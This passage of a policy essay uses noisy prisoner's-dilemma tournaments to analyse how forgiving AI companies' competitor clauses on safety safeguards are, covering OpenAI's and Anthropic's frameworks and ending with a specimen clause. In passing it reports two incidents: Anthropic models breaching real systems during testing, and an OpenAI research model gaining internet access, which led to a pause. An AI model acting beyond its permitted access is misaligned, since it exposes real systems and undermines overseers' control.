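| Generous tit-for-tat | 1.88 | 1.92 | 1.94 | −0.31 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.85 | −0.47 |

When a contrite player faces tit-for-tat, it can end a cycle of retaliation only if its own mistake started the cycle, whereas a generous player eventually ends the cycle whichever player started it. Against a contrite partner, a generous player does slightly worse than a contrite one, because after making a mistake it sometimes retaliates against the partner's justified response.

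Generosity beats contrition by 0.56 points against tit-for-tat, while contrition beats generosity by only 0.04 against a contrite partner. In a mixture of those two opponents, contrition wins only if contrite partners outnumber tit-for-tat players by about 15 to 1. A company that doesn't know whether its rivals have adapted to noise would therefore do better with generosity, unless it expects some of them to cut safeguards constantly. Even then, in a mixture of tit-for-tat players and constant cutters, generosity stays ahead until the cutters make up nearly two thirds.

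Win-stay lose-shift does well when paired with itself, scoring 1.94 points, and fairly well with generous players. When it plays tit-for-tat, a single mistake leads to a repeating three-round cycle in which each player cooperates only once. This fits Wu and Axelrod's conclusion that win-stay lose-shift isn't robust.

The table covers slips only. Misreadings would hurt contrition most.

### Larger software tournaments

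Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code for the 63 rules running again. They first repeated the tournament 25,000 times without noise. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the repetitions and a rule by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent, so Axelrod's single run could easily have produced a different winner.

With 1 percent noise, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated in 61 percent of rounds, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70 percent. Borufsen's rule came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can escape alternating and mutual defection, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative.

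This result is hard to reconcile with the 1991 tournament, in which the successful rules cooperated *more* than their partners. The most likely reason is that the opponents differed. A player can gain by cooperating less when many of the others don't punish it for doing so, and by cooperating more when most of them reciprocate. Knight and colleagues add that the noisy rerun isn't entirely fair to the original entrants, many of whom would have built in some error correction if the tournament instructions had mentioned noise.

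The rerun does not contradict Wu and Axelrod's result for generous tit-for-tat, because that rule was not among the 63 entries. When Knight and colleagues added newer rules to the original field, again without noise, a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgave a third of defections averaged 2.819 points a round, only slightly more than tit-for-tat's 2.812.

Harper and colleagues ran a much larger noisy tournament, with 176 rules, Axelrod's payoffs and a 5 percent chance that each move would flip. They repeated it 50,000 times. They had trained some of the rules with an evolutionary process that kept the best scorers and varied them over many generations.

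| Rank | Rule | How it treats defections | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DBS | ignores occasional departures from the opponent's usual behavior | 2.573 |
| 2 | neural network trained with noise | learned response | 2.534 |
| 3 | state machine trained with noise | learned response | 2.515 |
| 4 | neural network trained without noise | learned response | 2.410 |
| 8 | Omega tit-for-tat | cooperates twice to break an alternating echo, but gives up on opponents that seem random | 2.387 |
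| 9 | Spiteful tit-for-tat | defects forever after two defections in a row | 2.383 |

DBS, Au and Nau's program for telling accidental defections from intentional ones, won three quarters of the repetitions at 5 percent noise, but it doesn't win at 1 percent noise with its default settings. Its success suggests that judging whether a defection fits the opponent's record can work better than forgiving at random.

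Spiteful tit-for-tat is among the least forgiving rules, yet it finished ninth, only 0.004 points behind a rule built to repair echoes. A rule's rank is therefore a poor measure of how forgiving it is. When many opponents in a field never settle into cooperation, a player loses little by giving up on them.

Hutter tested a more forgiving use of the record, called Longterm tit-for-tat, against 239 rules at noise levels from 0 to 10 percent. A player using it follows ordinary tit-for-tat at first. After cooperating five times, the player overlooks the opponent's unprovoked defections unless they are significantly more frequent than errors alone would explain. Longterm tit-for-tat scored better than both generous and contrite tit-for-tat, especially when noise was strong, but it could not compete with the best rules in the field.

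The statistical test makes this rule hard to exploit over a long game. With 5 percent noise, it allows at most 28 unprovoked defections in 400 rounds, where accidents alone would produce an average of 20. In ten rounds it allows two, where accidents would produce an average of 0.5. An AI developer could therefore deliberately cut safeguards in at least one of ten releases without raising suspicion, and a clause-holder would need dozens of releases before the test became strict.

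### People facing strict and generous partners

Simulated opponents may not behave as people do. Van Lange and colleagues had participants play 53 rounds against a program that varied its response times to seem human, and analyzed the results for 184 participants. In each round, each side had ten coins and chose how many to give to the other. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a full guilder to the other side, so b/c was 2. The money was hypothetical, but the researchers told participants that earning more would improve their chances of winning a book voucher.

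The strict partner gave back as many coins as it had received in the previous round. The generous partner gave one more, up to the maximum of ten. In the noisy groups, the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight of the rounds. Participants knew this could happen, and they learned when it happened to their own gifts but not to their partner's. The table shows the average number of coins participants meant to give.

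| Noise | With a strict partner | With a generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.63 | 6.77 |
| in the participant's gifts | 5.47 | 6.57 |
| in the partner's gifts | 4.60 | 6.30 |
| in both | 5.15 | 6.81 |

Noise substantially reduced giving to the strict partner and had no clear effect on giving to the generous one. Two incidents were enough to cause this difference. Participants also rated the strict partner as less kind and more selfish when there was noise, although it followed the same rule. Their opinion of the generous partner hardly changed.

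But most of the benefit of generosity went to the participants. Across all groups, the partner earned 7.86 guilders a round when strict and 7.97 when generous, a difference too small to be reliable, while the pair's combined earnings rose from 15.58 to 16.77. A rough calculation from the average gifts suggests that generosity earned the partner about 0.3 guilders more per round with noise and 0.6 less without it. That loss is uncertain because the difference in giving without noise could be due to chance.

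An earlier experiment by the same team included four cases each of positive and negative noise. Noise again reduced cooperation only with the strict partner, but here participants facing noise did not cooperate significantly more with the generous partner than with the strict one. This agrees with Signorino's finding that negative noise does more harm, so generosity should matter most where mistakes mainly weaken safeguards.

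The generous partner resembles a clause under which a developer responds to each cut in safeguards with a smaller one. Companies should draw only limited conclusions from the results, though, because the partner was always a program with a fixed rule. The experiment shows how people respond to generosity but not whether they would choose it themselves. Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment on leniency addresses that question more directly.

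Van Lange and colleagues also describe conditions under which they expect generosity to fail. When errors affect at least half of all rounds, a player that gives slightly less than it receives does better in simulations, because players can no longer recognize good intentions. Generosity is also likely to fail among players who mainly want to beat one another, which is a real possibility among companies racing to build the same technology.

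### Language models as players

Recent tournaments with language models have so far shown little about forgiveness. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) set models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against classic rules in seven tournaments, producing almost 32,000 decisions. The experiment mainly varied the models' capability and the chance that each round would be the last, which ranged from 10 to 75 percent, so it is useful for studying the continuation factor δ but not for choosing how many mistakes to forgive.

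In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models also played against classic rules, using Axelrod's payoffs. The researchers warn that the wording of the instructions strongly influences how a model plays.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) comes closer to the situation of a company with a clause. Each model wrote a complete strategy in ordinary language, which the researchers converted into a program and entered in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. But the researchers compared models told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and "cooperative" covers many levels of forgiveness. A study in which models wrote clauses with stated forgiveness rates, and could read each other's clauses, would be more informative for AI developers.

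### What the tests leave out

AI companies may play far fewer rounds than any of these players. Matches in Axelrod's second tournament averaged 151 rounds. If each player slips in 1 percent of rounds, two players have only a 5 percent chance of finishing a match that long without an error. Over ten releases, the chance is 82 percent, so developers using tit-for-tat, its generous or contrite versions, or win-stay lose-shift would usually behave identically. If the slip rate is 5 percent, the chance of ten error-free releases falls to 36 percent, and the choice of rule would matter more often. Long tournaments also favor rules that learn. The best-scoring program in Hutter's tests does not adapt to its opponent until at least ten rounds have passed, and a race between companies could be over by then.

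All the players in these tests also face the same payoffs, but rival developers differ in how much they gain from one another's safeguards and how much they save by cutting their own. Under the baseline limit, a clause that forgives a third of cuts deters a rival whose b/c is 3 but not one whose b/c is 1.2. A rule can therefore score well on average against many opponents and still fail to deter the most important one.

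Most of the tests are also two-player games. Van Lange and colleagues cite simulations in which generosity became less useful as groups grew, and self-serving behavior was advantageous once a group had more than seven or eight members. Nine developers would exceed that size if each had to treat all the others as one group.

Tournament scores measure only the players' own results. In the calculation above, a generous player among contrite partners scores only 2 percent less than a contrite player, but safeguards are down 3.6 percent of the time instead of 2.0 percent, which nearly doubles everyone else's exposure. A tournament player can also make up for a bad round later, whereas a model theft or a disaster during one weakened release may be irreversible. If that danger is large, the number and severity of safeguard cuts should matter more than the average score.

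Finally, tournament players cannot read one another's rules, whereas rival developers can read a published clause. Harper and colleagues excluded any rule that inspected its opponent, and Hutter points out that tournament results don't account for others analyzing a rule and adjusting to it. Hutter therefore proposes two further requirements. A rule should cooperate reliably with a copy of itself despite noise, and an opponent who knows the rule should do best by cooperating.

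Hutter's high-scoring program initially met neither requirement. Adding conditions under which it returned to forgiving tit-for-tat fixed this but modestly lowered its tournament score. That trade is clearly worth making for a safeguard clause. A company could reasonably use the deterrence limit to rule out clauses that are too forgiving, then compare the rest in noisy tournaments.

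## How forgiving the clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic are

OpenAI and Anthropic have each stated how sure they must be about their rivals before they act, and what they may or must do then. Neither has published a forgiveness rate, but these conditions determine how many safeguard cuts go unanswered, so they can be compared with the rules from game theory.

### OpenAI's clause and its status

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* considers a rival that develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could lower the safeguards it requires in the same area. Three more conditions apply:

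- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The shorter version in OpenAI's announcement applies only if a rival *releases* the system. The full clause also covers systems that a rival has only developed, so whether a system has been released matters less than the shorter version suggests.

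OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, a filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm. The clause drew criticism immediately, and Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded. OpenAI was aware of the danger of a "race to the bottom on safety", since it says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid one.

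OpenAI's clause is probably still in force, but may not be for long. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its chapters on assessing and reducing risk contain no exception based on what competitors do, but OpenAI states there that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), dates to 2023.

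On September 1, however, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used that version to classify the company's new model, Astra, as the first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December, so rivals cannot know whether the clause will survive.

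### How OpenAI's clause works as a strategy

OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has cut its own, so its clause forgives any cut it cannot confirm. This works better than forgiving at random, because careful confirmation mainly removes false alarms, while random forgiveness reduces replies to real cuts and to false alarms in the same proportion. With the 80 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms used earlier, if a check eliminated every false alarm, detection could fall to 75 percent without weakening deterrence.

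The clause also differs from tit-for-tat because it compares levels of protection instead of copying moves. Suppose OpenAI and a rival have the same normal standard and the same clause, and the rival falls below that standard. OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but only to a level above the rival's. Once the rival restores its safeguards, OpenAI is the less protective of the two and has to restore its own. If the rival relaxed further in response to OpenAI, each company would have to stay more protective than the other, so both could comply only by returning to their normal standard.

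OpenAI's clause implies a return rule only if its condition still applies after OpenAI has made its change. OpenAI does not say whether it does, or when it would restore safeguards, so an explicit return rule would be safer. Safeguards also don't fit on a single scale. A company with strong filters and weak security could sincerely call itself more protective than a rival with the opposite strengths, and the rival could say the same.

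OpenAI's clause is a very weak deterrent. A threat to cut safeguards deters a rival mainly because the cut would increase a danger they share, but OpenAI may only make changes that do not meaningfully increase that danger. The rival therefore mostly risks losing some competitive advantage. OpenAI also says only that it *could* respond, and its response must be smaller than the rival's cut.

Suppose OpenAI notices 80 percent of a rival's safeguard cuts, confirms half of those, and never confirms a false alarm. Suppose also that it uses the clause in half of the confirmed cases, and that each response hurts the rival half as much as a full one would. With δ = 0.9, b/c would have to be about 11 to deter a cut. The clause protects OpenAI from being undercut but does little to deter rivals from cutting safeguards.

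OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less conspicuous way. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and reviews "any public evidence" of the safeguards on those models. The clause's conditions about confirmation and staying more protective do not apply to this step, so a misleading report about a rival could lower the standard for a new OpenAI model without anyone invoking the clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, which gives outsiders some chance of noticing.

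The framework makes few commitments about OpenAI's own lapses. OpenAI undertakes to review safeguards that seem not to be working and to investigate employees' reports of violations, but it does not promise to tell rivals or to accept their response. It was more open than this in 2026, when it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Axios reports that Anthropic then disclosed evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing. A good rule for admitted lapses should encourage one admission to follow another, but a single case cannot show that OpenAI's disclosure caused Anthropic's.

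### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's commitments are in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The wording here comes from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay if necessary, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
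| Competitors have strong safety measures | strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make such an argument | to match or exceed their overall risk reduction as far as it can tell, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could make at similar or lower cost | to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

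Anthropic would count its models as "highly capable" only if it concluded that they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI had plausibly caused a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The first two promises do not apply until Anthropic or a competitor is at or near that level, but the third has no such requirement.

Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its current protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. Its forgiveness rate for these safeguards is therefore 1. Nothing in the appendix permits Anthropic to cut an existing safeguard because a rival has done so. Only additional restraint, above all the promise to delay, depends on what rivals do.

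In the second scenario, one competitor with unclear safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay, even if all the others are demonstrably safe. The first scenario also requires clear evidence, so uncertainty about who is ahead removes that promise too. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one serious competitor cannot show that its models are safe. This may well be the usual situation in a close race, and it is also where restraint would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

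Anthropic can still choose to be careful in cases the appendix does not cover. In April 2026, it added that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases, but rivals cannot rely on this because Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

Anthropic makes it harder than OpenAI does to use rivals' weak safeguards as a justification. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly by comparison with other companies' models, it must publish what it knows about those companies' safeguards and how this affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. A mistaken belief that rivals' safeguards are weak could still influence the decision, but more people would have a chance to catch the mistake.

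Anthropic also comes closer to contrition in how it treats its own lapses. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, which must cover noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the safeguards described in the previous report. Staff can report violations anonymously. If a reported violation is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic promptly tells its board and *may* tell the public. A rival could therefore wait months to learn of a lapse, and Anthropic does not promise to accept the rival's response.

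### The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, committed the company to strong safeguards and to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that these commitments always had an exception. In the first version, from 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

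In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with the present arrangement. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start with strong safeguards and weaken them if competitors did not match them, but it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic now only recommends, for the whole industry, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

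The two arrangements would often lead to the same result with perfect information, but the starting point matters a great deal when information is poor. Suppose Anthropic recognizes 80 percent of real cuts and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe rivals. Suppose it also obtains strong evidence of safety for 80 percent of safe rivals and is wrongly reassured by 5 percent of unsafe ones. The table shows how often each arrangement would commit Anthropic to the higher standard.

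| Arrangement | One safe rival | Four safe rivals | Four rivals, one of which cuts | Smallest b/c that deters with four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start high, go lower on evidence of a cut | 95% | 81% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Start low, go higher on evidence that all are safe | 80% | 41% | 3% | 2.9 |

With one rival, both arrangements deter equally well, because a rival that keeps its safeguards instead of cutting them raises the chance of Anthropic's restraint by 75 percentage points. With four rivals, the new arrangement is a much weaker deterrent, because a safe company gets little in return if Anthropic remains unsure about any of the others. Better evidence of safety would help the new arrangement most. If Anthropic could obtain it for 95 percent of safe rivals, it would show restraint 81 percent of the time when all four rivals were safe, the same as under the old arrangement.

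If every developer adopts the new arrangement, they could also get stuck, each waiting for proof of the others' safety before making costly improvements. Game theorists call a tit-for-tat player that begins by defecting *suspicious*, and two suspicious players never start cooperating for the same reason. Anthropic's unconditional safeguards and its promise to match a competitor's better ones make this less likely, but that promise covers only improvements it can make at similar or lower cost.

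These figures assume that Anthropic would have kept its old promise, which is the main point in dispute. Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy organization GovAI, thought it unlikely that the company would ever have paused. If it would have kept the promise only half the time, then with four safe rivals it would have shown restraint in 41 percent of cases, the same as under the new arrangement, and the new arrangement would deter slightly better.

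Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative. Anthropic's public commitment to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate protection would do more damage to its reputation, and an actual pause would have been a strong warning to others. Reporting that risk is too high will not have the same effect if the company goes ahead anyway. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the old commitment was firmer than it was.

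They came to see the change more favorably for two main reasons. They thought it better to drop a promise openly than to leave in place one that the company would not honor. They also valued the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, for making Anthropic's risks and plans more visible, although both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. Anthropic also defended the rewrite by arguing that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

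Williams and Freund still think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They also worry that others will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and skip the new reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. That echo would start from a change in wording, even though Anthropic lowered no existing safeguard.

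It is unclear how widely such wording has spread. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common element, but not competitor clauses. However, the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, which suggests that firm unilateral commitments are becoming less common.

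### The pauses of late 2026

While their written commitments were becoming more conditional, both companies slowed down unilaterally, OpenAI first. Besides pausing training for two weeks in August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and made a significant number of projects involving Astra wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities as background to these steps.

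A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI says this pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help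 improve later ones.

Neither company presented its pause as a response to the other's. Both cited problems with their own models or security. Such problems were becoming more serious for both companies, so they might have slowed down at about the same time without any reciprocity. The pauses still suggest that some precautions are worth taking even when nobody has promised to match them. This is some evidence for an assurance game, or for a negative c, at least for short delays. The evidence is weaker for delays long enough to lose the lead.

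Hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI proposed this as a shared rule without matching Anthropic's delay, and left the exact thresholds open. To help establish a common yardstick, it also decided to publish its models' past scores on one measure of ability. OpenAI had said in an earlier policy statement that it would work with other leading developers on voluntary standards with or without government support.

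Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects good practices to spread without a threat to cut safeguards. When a new employee chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" avoids the danger of an echo, because the penalty for lagging behind is a lost recruit rather than a weakened safeguard. But it works only for practices that outsiders can see, and Amodei acknowledges that competition also pushes companies in the other direction.

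One advantage of matching delays rather than other safeguards is that companies can measure delays in days. Outsiders cannot see when a company begins training a model, but evaluators with access similar to employees' could confirm the date, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. If rivals accepted similar evaluators, a promise to match delays would involve much less noise than a promise to match safeguards in general.

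### A specimen clause

The following clause combines the rules from earlier sections with the parts of the two policies that work well. It is an illustration, and no company has adopted it.

1. *Floor.* We keep the safeguards in List A whatever other developers do. The rest of this clause applies only to those in List B.
2. *Finding.* We respond to another developer only if our outside evaluator finds that its latest major release weakened a safeguard comparable to one in List B.
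3. *Allowance.* Our response is four fifths as large as the cut that the evaluator found.
4. *Admitted lapses.* We do not respond if the developer reported the lapse before anyone else discovered it, has repaired it, and can show the evaluator from records made at the time that it was an accident.
5. *Return.* Our response lasts for one release. We then restore our safeguards in full, unless the evaluator finds another cut in the developer's latest release.
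6. *Our own lapses.* We report our own lapses to the evaluator within 30 days. We do not treat another developer's response to them as a cut.

A response four fifths as large as the cut works like forgiving a fifth of cuts at random. With the earlier figures for detection, false alarms and δ, this 20 percent forgiveness rate is below the deterrence limit of 26 percent at b/c = 2, and the clause deters cuts as long as b/c is at least 1.85.

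For admitted lapses, suppose the evaluator mistakes one accident in five for a deliberate cut and one deliberate cut in five for an accident. The table shows how much a rival can expect to lose through responses.

| What the rival does | Expected cost of responses at b/c = 2 |
|---|---|
| keeps its safeguards | 0.07c |
| slips and reports it | 0.29c |
| slips and hides it | 1.15c |
| cuts deliberately and hides it | 1.15c |
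| cuts deliberately and reports it as an accident | 1.15c |

In the first case, the accidental cut, a faulty update switches off part of the rival's monitoring at release 2. The rival finds, reports and repairs the fault, and hands over its logs. Four times in five, the evaluator accepts the explanation, and the clause-holder keeps its safeguards at release 3. The episode then ends without a response, whereas tit-for-tat would have started an echo of retaliation.

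If the evaluator wrongly calls the lapse deliberate, the clause-holder cuts its own safeguards at release 3 by four fifths of the lapse. A rival with the same clause accepts the cut, and both companies have full safeguards at release 4. A rival that plays ordinary tit-for-tat copies the cut instead, which starts an echo that gradually fades. Each of the clause-holder's cuts is four fifths the size of its previous one, so its cut at release 7 is about half the size of the original lapse.

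Reporting an accident lowers the rival's expected loss from responses by 0.86c, so the rival has a reason to report it unless admitting the lapse would do more legal and commercial damage than that.

Suppose the rival switches off the same monitoring on purpose to save c. If it says nothing, the evaluator discovers the cut four times in five, and the clause-holder responds at release 3. The rival's expected loss is 1.15c, which is 1.08c more than if it had kept its safeguards. Since the cut saves only c, the rival ends up 0.08c worse off on average. Calling the cut an accident does not help, because the evaluator detects the lie often enough that the expected loss is the same.

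If the rival restores its monitoring at release 3, the clause-holder restores its own safeguards at release 4. If the rival keeps cutting, it faces the same unfavorable odds at every release. But the margin of 0.08c is thin, and a company that believed b/c was just below 2 would need a smaller allowance. At b/c = 3, a deliberate cut would leave the rival 1.62c worse off, which is a much wider margin.

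The two lists would be the hardest part to draft. Safeguards against irreversible disasters belong in List A, where no dispute with a rival can weaken them. But each safeguard moved to List A leaves the rival with less to lose. If List B contained only minor safeguards, a response might harm the rival too little to deter it from cutting safeguards, whatever the allowance. A company could add voluntary delays like Anthropic's to List B. Ending such a delay early would deprive rivals of some competitive relief and some safety, while leaving the company's existing protections in place.
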